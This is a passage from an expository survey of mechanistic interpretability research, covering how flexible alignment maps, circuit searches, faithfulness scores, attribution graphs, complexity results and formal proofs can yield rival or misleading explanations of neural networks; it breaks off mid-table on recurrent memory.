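A more flexible map can make a network appear to use an algorithm that it doesn't use. Suppose another network for the same task has a layer with two numbers. The first, d₁, is 1 if x₁ = x₂ and 0 otherwise. The second, d₂, is already the final answer, with 1 for yes. The later layers ignore d₁ and output d₂ without comparing anything.

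We can now recode the layer as d₁ and *e*, where *e* is 1 if d₁ and d₂ are equal and 0 if they differ. Since d₂ encodes whether the two equalities agree, *e* is 1 exactly when x₃ = x₄. The recoded layer therefore seems to hold both equalities for the later layers to compare.

The swaps confirm this. In a base where both pairs match, d₁, d₂ and *e* are all 1. We then copy in d₁ = 0 from a source where x₁ and x₂ differ. To get back to the original numbers, we need the d₂ that keeps *e* at 1, which is 0. The network outputs 0, meaning no, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap works too. But we did the comparison when we reversed the map, and the network only copied the result.

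Geiger and colleagues use this recoding to make a more neutral point, that we can divide one system into different sets of variables, each with its own natural interventions. A rotation couldn't have produced the recoding, because rotations only compute weighted sums, and no weighted sum reveals whether two numbers are equal.

### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter and colleagues prove that the problem is completely general. If we put no limit on the alignment map, then for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions, some map makes the two agree on every swap:

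- We could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This holds for text and for digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the activations would make the rest of the network give that answer.
- The network is deep and wide enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
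- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the algorithm's answers into the map. Because each input produces different activations, the map can give each input its own code, in which every number is enough to identify the input and so to work out the value the algorithm would have stored. A swap combines numbers from two inputs' codes, which usually produces a code that belongs to no real input. The map has to turn this code back into activations, but the choice of activations is still free, so the proof uses ones that lead the network to the algorithm's answer. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist, and because activations vary continuously, there are always enough unused ones.

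So the network only has to preserve its input and be capable of giving every answer. The map supplies the algorithm.

The conditions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly meet the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail when a model has a very large vocabulary, though this seems rare in practice. The network with four hidden units fails the second condition, so the algorithm that copies x₁ could not align with it.

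### Finding algorithms in random networks

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. They began with small networks of three layers of 16 units that solved the equality task almost perfectly. Each of x₁ to x₄ was now a list of four numbers.

When the map was a rotation, agreement with the two algorithms that compute equalities fell substantially in the third layer. A researcher would normally infer that the network stores the equalities in its earlier layers. With a more flexible map, an invertible neural network, agreement was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer suggested a particular location. Agreement with the algorithm that copies x₁ stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their flexible map, because the activations do seem to contain the value of x₁.

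Networks whose weights are still random can't do the task at all, yet even in these networks the most flexible map reached over 80% agreement with the algorithm that compares two equalities.

The task used for language models was *indirect object identification*. The model is given a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores one fact, whether the giver was named first or second, and answers with the other name. If we copy that fact into this example from a text where the first person is the giver, the answer should change from "Juana" to "Kristi".

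The models came from the Pythia family and had between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only those with 160 million or more learned the task. With a flexible map, agreement between the algorithm and the model was 100% at every size when the weights were random. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models after full training, even though they still couldn't do the task. That alignment was less close than when their weights were random.

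The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they fail its last condition. That condition matters when the base and the source are the same input. The swap then changes nothing, so the map can't help and the network must produce the right answer on its own. A test that pairs different texts will rarely or never include this case. The case would be easy to add, and a model that can't do the task would fail it.

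### An old argument about probes

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss an algorithm that the network runs on values it stores non-linearly, but with more powerful maps they may find an algorithm that the network doesn't run. Nobody has a principled rule for deciding how powerful the maps should be.

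Researchers had much the same argument about how powerful a probe should be allowed to be. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers tried measuring how much a probe could memorize, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and preferring probes that gave the shortest description of the data, but none of these methods settled it.

Interventions depend on the network's own response, which seemed to guard against results that came from a clever probe rather than the network. An alignment map can still produce such results because it writes activations as well as reading them. It extracts a value from the source, as a probe would, and then sets the activations that the rest of the network receives.

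The theorem doesn't apply when the map is restricted to linear functions, but some false matches are still possible. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine an English model that chooses between "is" and "are" by checking whether the subject is singular or plural. They add one unit that records the subject's gender but affects nothing else in the model, so the model's behaviour stays the same.

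Let *g* be the value of the new unit, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Let *n* be the value that decides the verb, −1 for singular and +1 for plural. One linear map replaces the pair (*g*, *n*) with (*g*, *n* − *g*). For "The man next to the counter", *g* and *n* are both −1, so *n* − *g* is 0. If we copy *g* = +1 from a sentence about a woman, leave *n* − *g* at 0, and reverse the map, *n* becomes +1 and the model writes "are".

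The map has connected a unit that only records the subject's gender to a direction that controls the verb, so gender appears to control the verb. *Parasite Features* reports false matches of this kind in real models on two tasks, verb agreement and two-digit addition, with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

Ordinary runs are enough to expose the mistake about gender, since the model writes "is" after both "The man" and "The woman", but they won't always expose such mistakes. According to the same paper, a model can have a direction that adds a constant to its sums. Suppose another direction marks the sums whose last digits add up to ten or more. A map that connected the two could make it look as if the model stores a "carry", as people do when they add on paper. The model's ordinary answers would all be consistent with that explanation, because it adds correctly by some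 other method.

### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

The ambiguity arises even without elaborate maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough for them to check nearly every candidate. They asked whether mechanistic explanations are *identifiable*, meaning that the evidence and the standards of validity pick out one explanation and exclude incompatible ones.

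The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. We can build XOR from simpler logic gates in more than one way. We can require that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or we can check whether the first is 1 without the second or the second is 1 without the first. To explain the network mechanistically, we should say which gates it uses and where it computes them.

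Méloux and colleagues searched in both directions that researchers use. They first looked for *circuits*, subsets of the network's units and connections that still compute XOR with everything else removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to label the units in each circuit as logic gates, accepting any labels consistent with the activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid labelings on average, for a total of 45,543.

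They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for groups of units that matched its values under swaps. They tested only 2 of the 56 algorithms that their scheme allows for XOR. Both aligned perfectly with the network, in 159 different ways, so a perfect match did not establish which algorithm the network used or where. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the more general point that agreement under interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable.

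The search found so many circuit readings partly because XOR is such a simple task. It has only four combinations of inputs (plus a little noise), so a unit's label has to fit only four cases, and many labels do. The search also never tested the labels with interventions. The 159 alignments are more worrying because they passed that stricter test.

Larger networks had more possible explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

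They also trained a network with two layers of 128 units to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 too.

None of this work was done on a language model, where such searches are impossible. A language model has to handle far more inputs, which should rule out many explanations, but it also has far more parts that could be combined into explanations. Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why, which seems fair. Nobody has shown how severe the problem is in language models, either.

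### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the usual score is a reliable way to choose the best circuit when many pass.

Researchers normally judge a circuit by its *faithfulness*. They replace the signals from outside the circuit and measure how closely the model's output probabilities still match the originals. The replacements may be activations from another prompt, average activations or zeros. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size and checked how well each reproduced the intact model's answers on 100 new prompts, always using activations from other prompts as the replacements. On one task, they counted correct answers instead. They recorded an error whenever the more faithful circuit did worse on the new prompts.

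The experiments used four tasks from pretrained language models, including indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, and ten from small artificial models whose mechanisms were known in advance. One experiment swapped some parts of a known circuit for others, to test the faithfulness score without relying on any method of finding circuits. With replacements from other prompts, the worse of two edited circuits had the better faithfulness score in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four language-model tasks.

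They then ran four automatic methods for finding circuits, 30 times on each task. These are the results for the language models, where the loss is the average drop in performance on new prompts when faithfulness chose wrongly:

| Method | Wrong choices, signals from other prompts | Loss (points) | Wrong choices, zeros | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 44.1% | 4.07 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 37.6% | 1.44 |
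| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 39.9% | 1.40 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 42.9% | 11.75 |

With signals from other prompts, most of the errors were small. One percentage point is about one prompt in a hundred, so some of these circuits may be equally good and differ only by chance. The faithfulness score also measures probabilities, while the check on new prompts mostly counts answers, so they may disagree when two circuits are nearly tied. The results with zeros are harder to dismiss. On a task that involves completing a range of years, the worse of two edited circuits scored higher on faithfulness in 53.4% of pairs, close to the rate expected by chance, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

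Geng and colleagues blame what they call *context distortion*. A circuit's parts normally work with signals from the rest of the network, and replacing those signals changes the parts' working conditions. A circuit may then score well because it still works with the replacements. To test this, they selected 100 errors that had persisted on new prompts and restored some of the original signals. This reversed the preference in 96 cases. The search could try up to 50 sets of signals per case, which makes success easier, but each repair also had to work on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

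We can't tell from the study which circuit is the model's real mechanism because, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a circuit can reproduce a model's answers through a different mechanism. But if the higher-scoring circuit is sometimes worse even at reproducing those answers, a slightly higher score is a poor reason to prefer one mechanism over another.

### Can anything break the tie?

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a reasonable number of examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs. The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, since building it requires knowing the right response to every possible swap.

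They tested this on indirect object identification by training a map on texts with one set of names and testing it on texts with another. Agreement was low, which is encouraging because it means a demanding test can detect a map that relies on memorization. But the maps that found algorithms in random models had passed a test on new examples that didn't include unfamiliar names. Researchers therefore have to hold back the kind of data on which a memorized map would fail, and to choose that data they need some idea of how a map might succeed without capturing the network's algorithm. Geiger and colleagues likewise think generalization and prediction are the best place to look for limits on the map.

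Another reply is to consider how complicated the map has to be. Sutter and colleagues followed the largest Pythia model through training, and it began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. An eight-layer map gave almost perfect agreement at every stage, even before training began. Maps with only one or two layers reached perfect agreement later in training. A linear map came close only when the model had finished training, and its agreement improved at roughly the same time as the model's performance.

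This strongly suggests that training put something into the model that simple maps can find. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. Comparing trained and random models is still useful without a theory. If a map finds an algorithm equally well in both, its success is no evidence that the trained model uses the algorithm. Random transformers provided the same check for sparse autoencoders.

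We could also decide in advance to prefer simple explanations or simple codes. For instance, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that a network and an algorithm may have several alignments, and defines representations using linear maps that can't stretch activations. Such rules exclude a lot, but preferring linear maps relies on an assumption about how the network stores information, and the gender example shows that false matches can remain even when the assumption is correct. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why one extra unit should count against an entirely different account of what a network does.

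Perhaps we don't need a single explanation. Physicists accept both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different basic quantities but make identical predictions about the same motion. Méloux and colleagues describe a debate in which critics objected that a swap can work through a normally dormant pathway in the model. Defenders of the method replied that researchers could still use the resulting explanation to predict and control the model.

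For some purposes that is a good answer, since someone who wants to change how a model completes a sentence can use any explanation that lets them do it. But the comparison with physics holds only if the rival explanations make the same predictions on all inputs, and explanations that agree on familiar inputs may still disagree on others.

Where rival explanations make different predictions, we can at least test them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes showing that a part matters from showing what it does, and recommends interventions on which the competing accounts disagree. In its example from neuroscience, briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops the bird from singing, but after permanent damage to the same region, the bird soon recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted circuits further along, so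 it did not show that the region produces the song.

Some rival algorithms can't be told apart by changing the values a layer stores. In the network that stores d₁ and the final answer d₂, changing d₁ alone doesn't change the output. We would expect the same result if the later layers compared two equalities, because in the recoded version changing d₁ alone reverses both equalities, so they still agree or disagree as before. This holds for any other change to those two numbers, because the map translates it into a change to the two equalities. The evidence against the recoding has to come from the weights after the layer, which pass on d₂ and don't use d₁.

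## Can understanding of the parts be assembled into understanding of the whole?

Even if researchers could settle the disputes over rival explanations and say what every unit in a network does, they would still have to explain how the units produce an answer together. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains, and two of them once tried their field's methods on a machine that engineers already understand.

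### A microprocessor running Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip and built a simulator that tracks its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had the full wiring diagram and a record of every transistor's state at every moment, and they could disable any part.

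Engineers understand this chip at several levels. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves or adds numbers held in small stores called registers. The part that adds is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how much of this hierarchy the methods would recover.

| Method | What it found | What was wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
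| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needed | No transistor is specialized for a game |
| Comparing transistors with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors with a strong relationship | The five shown as examples have no direct role in brightness |
| Sorting transistors by their wiring | Several "types" | The chip has only one physical type |
| Predicting one region's activity from another's | Some real influences between regions | It missed other influences |
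| Compressing all the activity into six signals | Matches with the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | It said little about how the chip processes information |

When Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one by one, 1,560 of them stopped all three games from starting and 186 stopped only one. Those 186 belong to simple functions such as addition, which one game happened to need in a particular way while starting up. This first result is the easiest to misread, because someone who knew nothing about chips might conclude that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

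Many of the findings were true, but together they did not explain how the chip works. More data would not have helped, because Jonas and Kording already had nearly everything there was to record.

Interpretability researchers similarly switch off parts of a network, label neurons by what activates them, and compress activations into a smaller number of features. But they can choose their inputs much more carefully, for instance by comparing two prompts that differ in a single name. Jonas and Kording had only whole games, and they say their results would have meant far more if they had controlled which instructions the chip was executing. They add that anyone who knew that chips contain adders could have looked for one. Nanda and colleagues succeeded with the modular addition network partly because they could recognize the trigonometry in it.

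In another respect, the chip was the easier case because engineers had designed it in modules with a clear hierarchy, whereas nobody designed the inside of a language model. The study is therefore good evidence that complete data and a set of standard methods aren't enough, but weaker evidence about what researchers could achieve with better experiments and a good hypothesis.

### How researchers find a circuit

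*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the search for a circuit as a cycle. Researchers divide the network into parts, propose what the parts do, and test the proposal with interventions. If the proposal fails, they revise it and test it again.

The best-known example is the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In the text about Juana and Kristi, where Kristi gives the mango away, the model should write "Juana". A natural measure of success is how much higher the model scores "Juana" than "Kristi". To find the circuit, researchers replace the output of one attention head with its output on other texts and check whether this gap shrinks. They start with the heads that affect the final answer directly, then work back towards the input by looking for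 earlier heads that influence those.

The finished circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Broadly, some heads detect that "Kristi" has occurred before, and others use this to steer attention away from her name. A final group attends to the remaining name, "Juana", and copies it to the output.

Wang and colleagues measured the circuit's faithfulness, as is usual, and also tested its completeness and minimality. A circuit is *complete* if it includes every important part, so removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should do similar damage. It is also *minimal* if it has no unnecessary parts. The results supported the circuit but also pointed to gaps.

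Later researchers found a gap when they tried texts in which both names occur twice. The algorithm described above removes every repeated name, so it should have no name left to output. The model could still do the task, and so could the circuit, through a mechanism missing from the original account. The heads that Wang and colleagues found were the right ones for a wider range of texts than their description of those heads could explain.

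This was one task in one small model, and nobody could repeat the work by hand for everything a language model does. According to Sawant and Krejčí, the field relies on the *universality hypothesis*, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. They think efforts to understand large language models would be practically doomed without it. The evidence from modular addition is mixed. Many networks learn similar circuits for it, but some training settings produce a different mechanism.

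### Why parts resist separate study

The circuit's last group consists of three heads that copy the name. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three, the gap between the two names' scores fell by only about 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads that had done little before began copying the name instead, which researchers call *self-repair*.

Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that self-repair occurs in several families of language models and on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from prompt to prompt, sometimes exceeding the original effect.

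Normalization is part of the reason that removing a head can lower support for the right answer by less than the head contributed. Before a model computes its output, it divides the final vector by roughly its length. Suppose the vector is (3, 4), its first entry supports the right answer, and one head contributed (1, 1) to it. Normalization turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). Without the head, the vector is (2, 3), which becomes (0.55, 0.83). The head supplied a third of the support for the right answer, but removing it lowers that support by only about 8%, even if every other head does exactly what it did before.

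Self-repair makes important parts look unimportant, but removing parts can also make unnecessary ones look essential. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Six parts compute the following values, and the network outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| A | x₂ |
| B and C | x₁ |
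| D and E | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
| F | always 0 |

B and C cancel out, as do D and E, so the network outputs x₂. Removing any one of the first five parts makes it give wrong answers. A researcher who tested the parts one at a time would therefore call five of the six essential, although A is enough on its own.

The example also shows that we can't say what a part contributes without saying which other parts are present. Adding B to A alone ruins the output, but B and D together compute x₂ without A, and that circuit doesn't work without B. The study of rival circuits by Geng and colleagues found a similar effect in language models, where restoring a few of the original signals from outside a circuit often changed which of two circuits was judged better.

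### Replacing the model with a more readable one

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a second model that imitates the original using features that are easier to label. They then trace how those features influence one another on a particular prompt, instead of removing parts one by one. Anthropic calls the result an *attribution graph*.

To build a *replacement model*, researchers replace the original model's feedforward parts with a *cross-layer transcoder* and keep its attention heads. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a feedforward part's output from that part's input. It is called "cross-layer" because a feature can contribute to the output at its own layer and at every later one.

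In an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features. The replacement model's most probable next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts excluded tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or with at least 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

Errors can build up from layer to layer. The test model has 17 feedforward layers. If each layer's replacement had an independent 4% chance of spoiling the answer, the model would keep the right answer only half the time with all 17 replaced. Real errors aren't independent, but this shows how replacements that are fairly accurate individually can be rather inaccurate when combined.

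Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a corrected version for each prompt, called the *local replacement model*. At each layer and token, they add an *error term* equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong. They also fix the attention patterns and the normalization at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

The error term guarantees this match, so the match is no evidence that the two models work the same way. Suppose a feedforward part's real output is 10 and the features account for 7, so the error term is 3. If we change the input so that the real output falls to 4 and the features account for 3, the fixed error term brings the total to 6 instead of 4. To test a graph, the researchers change some features in the original model and check whether the others respond as the graph predicts. They report that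 the results generally matched the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for saying their first letter in the right position, and those features activate others for saying "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is in an acronym that already has its N.

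The word "National" has almost no influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting which tokens the attention heads attend to. The graph can't show this, because it takes the attention patterns as given. It shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why. For tasks that depend mostly on choosing the right word to attend to, as with Juana and Kristi, the graph could be missing most of the explanation.

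The full graphs are also too big to read, and can have millions of connections even for short prompts. An automatic procedure keeps the most influential parts. It typically removes about nine tenths of the features and other nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The smaller graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers then group and label its parts by hand.

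In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the work, concludes that the method is good for exploration but not for analysing prompts in bulk. Anthropic later released tools for making the graphs, and its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), says only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

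Even a perfect attribution graph would explain only one token on one prompt. The transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, so in principle researchers could read general rules from them. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the addition of small numbers. For other tasks, the weights were often harder to interpret than the graphs, because many connections between features interfere with the meaningful ones.

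Researchers have since filled in the missing attention patterns for individual behaviours. The study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, explained why certain heads attend where they do. But that took detailed work on one narrow skill and doesn't provide a procedure for explaining the next one.

### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

Automating the search would help, but there are too many possible circuits to test one by one. A circuit can include or leave out each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, which gives 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2.2 × 10⁴³. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years. Even if we knew that the right circuit had exactly 26 heads, about 3 × 10²⁸ candidates would remain.

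A problem can have many candidate solutions and still be easy. Navigation software finds the shortest of an enormous number of routes between two cities almost at once, because it can exclude most of them without checking them. Finding circuits would also be easy if most candidates could be excluded in a similar way.

In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked whether, given a feedforward network of ReLU units, one input and a number *u*, at most *u* of the units could produce the network's output on that input by themselves. They proved that there is almost certainly no shortcut that always answers this question.

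This problem is *NP-hard*. If P is not equal to NP, as is widely believed but not proven, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

The proof converts another hard problem into a question about circuits. Suppose we have a list of people and know which of them are acquainted, and we want to know whether some *k* of them all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues construct a network with one unit for each person, one for each acquainted pair, and two more. They set the weights so that the network has a circuit of

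$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2} + k + 2$$

units exactly when such a group exists. For a group of three, the circuit has three units for people, three for pairs and the two extra ones, which makes eight. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also be a fast method for finding groups of acquaintances, and computer scientists have looked for one of those for decades without success.

In a second paper, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many more questions that researchers ask about circuits. "Easy" in the table below means that an algorithm can always answer in a time that grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem:

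| Question | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Which units respond strongly to one list of inputs but not to another? | Easy | Unknown |
| Which circuit gives the network's output and has at least one unit known to be essential to it? | Easy | Unknown |
| Can at most *u* units give the network's output by themselves? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most *u* units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
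| Does the output survive the loss of any *k* units from a chosen set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

*NP-complete* problems are hard to solve, but we can quickly check a proposed solution. For example, we can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it. *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* problems are probably harder still. If a circuit has to match the network on every input, even checking it is difficult, because we may have to consider all the inputs. For *coNP-complete* problems, we can quickly check a counterexample. For instance, we can refute the claim that losing any *k* units leaves the output unchanged by finding one set of *k* units whose loss changes it.

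The easy questions in this table are about what individual units respond to, or require only one unit known to be essential. The hard ones are about which units work together, or how well the network would work without various combinations of them. This gives some mathematical support to the impression that a network's parts are easier to study than the whole.

Finding small circuits is hard even when the number of layers is limited, and no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest. But some hard questions are manageable on a small scale. For example, checking whether a model can repair itself after losing any combination of 20 chosen units takes only about a million tests.

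### Does the worst case matter?

NP-hardness describes the worst case. These proofs use networks whose weights encode puzzles about acquaintances, and training is unlikely to produce similar weights. Many practical problems, such as making timetables, are also NP-hard, yet computers solve large examples of them. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the NP-complete questions in their table can be translated into a standard logical problem for which good software exists.

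They also accept that trained networks could have some structure that makes circuits easier to find. But they think the evidence so far is against it, because automatic methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or contain unnecessary parts. This evidence is weaker than the theorems, since the methods may be doing badly because the problem is hard or because they are not very good.

Researchers may not need the smallest circuit, either. One common method tests the parts in order and removes each one whose loss makes little difference. For the heads of GPT-2 small, that takes only 144 tests. Adolfi and colleagues say that such methods are well suited to the second question in the table, which may be why they often find something interesting. But the resulting circuit may contain many unnecessary parts. In the six-part toy network, the method removes only F and keeps the other five parts,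 although A alone is enough.

The theorems mostly concern circuits that reproduce the network's output exactly, but researchers usually accept a circuit whose output is close. Adolfi and colleagues list the approximate case as a question for future work. Finding an approximate circuit could be much easier, though such a circuit may not be good enough for somebody who needs a guarantee.

### Circuits with guarantees

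Hadad and colleagues showed in 2026 that researchers can get guarantees about circuits in small networks. They studied image classifiers trained on standard sets of pictures, such as handwritten digits and traffic signs. Researchers usually check a circuit by comparing it with the network on a sample of images. Hadad and colleagues instead ran the two side by side in a *verifier*, a program that can prove statements about all the inputs in a region. They used it to look for a proof that no small change to the sample images could make the two outputs differ by more than a set amount.

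For each dataset they found 100 circuits by each method. The table gives the share that stayed faithful under all such changes, with the average size and search time:

| Images | Faithful throughout, from samples | Faithful throughout, with verifier | Parts, samples / verifier | Seconds, samples / verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 / 2,971 |
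| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 / 612 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 / 991 |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 / 180 |

The 100% figure is no surprise, because the method keeps only what the verifier can prove. The more useful findings are that most circuits from the usual method failed, and that a reliable circuit needed only a few more parts. Slight changes to the sample images were enough to cause the failures.

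Hadad and colleagues also found that removing parts one at a time works well if adding parts can never spoil a faithful circuit. The method then always ends with a circuit from which no part or combination of parts can be removed without making it unfaithful. The toy network violates this condition because adding B to A spoils the output. But the condition can hold under a stricter test of faithfulness, which requires a circuit to keep working whatever values the other parts take within a wide enough range.

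With this stricter test, they could also estimate how far a circuit was from the smallest possible. They looked for small sets of parts where every faithful circuit must include at least one part from each set, which puts a lower limit on a circuit's size. Finding that limit is an NP-complete problem, but ordinary software could solve it for these networks, and some of the circuits were exactly as small as the limit allowed.

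This supports the view that worst-case hardness need not stop researchers in practice, but only for small networks and with up to about 18,000 times as much computation as sampling. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle the most capable models. The guarantees also don't cover what the parts of a circuit mean.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues suggested using proofs to measure how well we understand a whole network. Suppose we want to prove that a network gives the right answer on at least 95% of its possible inputs. We could run it on every input and count the correct answers. This proof needs no understanding of the network, but it is extremely long. To make it shorter, we have to use some fact about how the network works that covers many inputs at once. A short proof of a strong guarantee is therefore evidence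 that we understand something about the network.

Researchers have tried to use an understanding of a network's parts to prove that the whole works. They tested this on small transformers with one attention layer, trained to output the largest number in a short list. There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. But the network simply pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can check, without going through all the lists, that larger numbers always attract enough extra attention and that copying works for each number.

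Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. Among proofs that relied on a mechanism, those that described it more faithfully gave stronger guarantees.

The main obstacle was *structureless* error, the many small contributions with no apparent pattern that remained in the weights after the main mechanism had been explained. If there are 100 of these, each at most 0.01 in size and with random signs, they will usually add up to about 0.1 or less. But a short proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 1. If the right answer leads by only 0.5, the proof fails even though the network would almost never make a mistake. A tighter bound requires examining the contributions in detail, which makes the proof long.

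Error terms in attribution graphs raise a similar problem. Each unexplained remainder may be small, but we can't tell whether they are harmless together without knowing something about how they combine.

Later studies applied the method to other small networks, one to networks that do modular addition and another to networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, which make 14,400 pairs. The second study's explanation led to a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, with a proof that ran about three times as fast as checking every pair. Earlier papers on the same task had looked convincing, but their explanations gave no useful guarantee, so the proofs revealed gaps that other tests had missed.

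Nobody has produced a comparable proof for a large language model. The measure is also stricter than everyday understanding, since a person can know how an engine works without being able to prove it will start. And people may not find a short proof enlightening.

Some researchers would give up on guarantees and on assembling an understanding of the whole from its parts. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that everything in a neural network is open to inspection and that the obstacle to a theory is complexity. They favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over proofs about the worst case, much as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each molecule. Simple laws of this kind already predict how a model's overall performance improves with its size and the amount of training data. These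 laws don't explain why a model gave a particular answer, and Simon and colleagues expect mechanistic interpretability to remain necessary alongside their theory, as biology is alongside physics.

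## What does a snapshot of activations miss when a network has memory?

The circuits, graphs and proofs described so far mostly explain a single pass through a network, in which an input goes in and an answer comes out. Many networks also carry something over from one step to the next, so the same input can lead to different actions at different times. We can write such a system as two equations:

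$$m_{t+1} = U(m_t, x_t)$$
$$a_t = P(m_t, x_t)$$

Here *x* is the input at step *t*, *m* is the memory state, *a* is the action and *P* is the policy. *U* is the *update rule*, which turns the current memory and input into the next memory. The weights determine both *P* and *U*. A snapshot of the activations at one step may show what the memory holds, but it shows the update rule applied to only one memory state and one input.

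### One bit of memory

Suppose the memory is a single bit that starts at 0. Each input is 0 or 1, and the policy is to press a button if the bit is 1. The update rule could be XOR, which flips the bit whenever the input is 1, or OR, which sets the bit to 1 when the first 1 arrives and keeps it there.

| Inputs | Bit after each input, XOR | Bit after each input, OR |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
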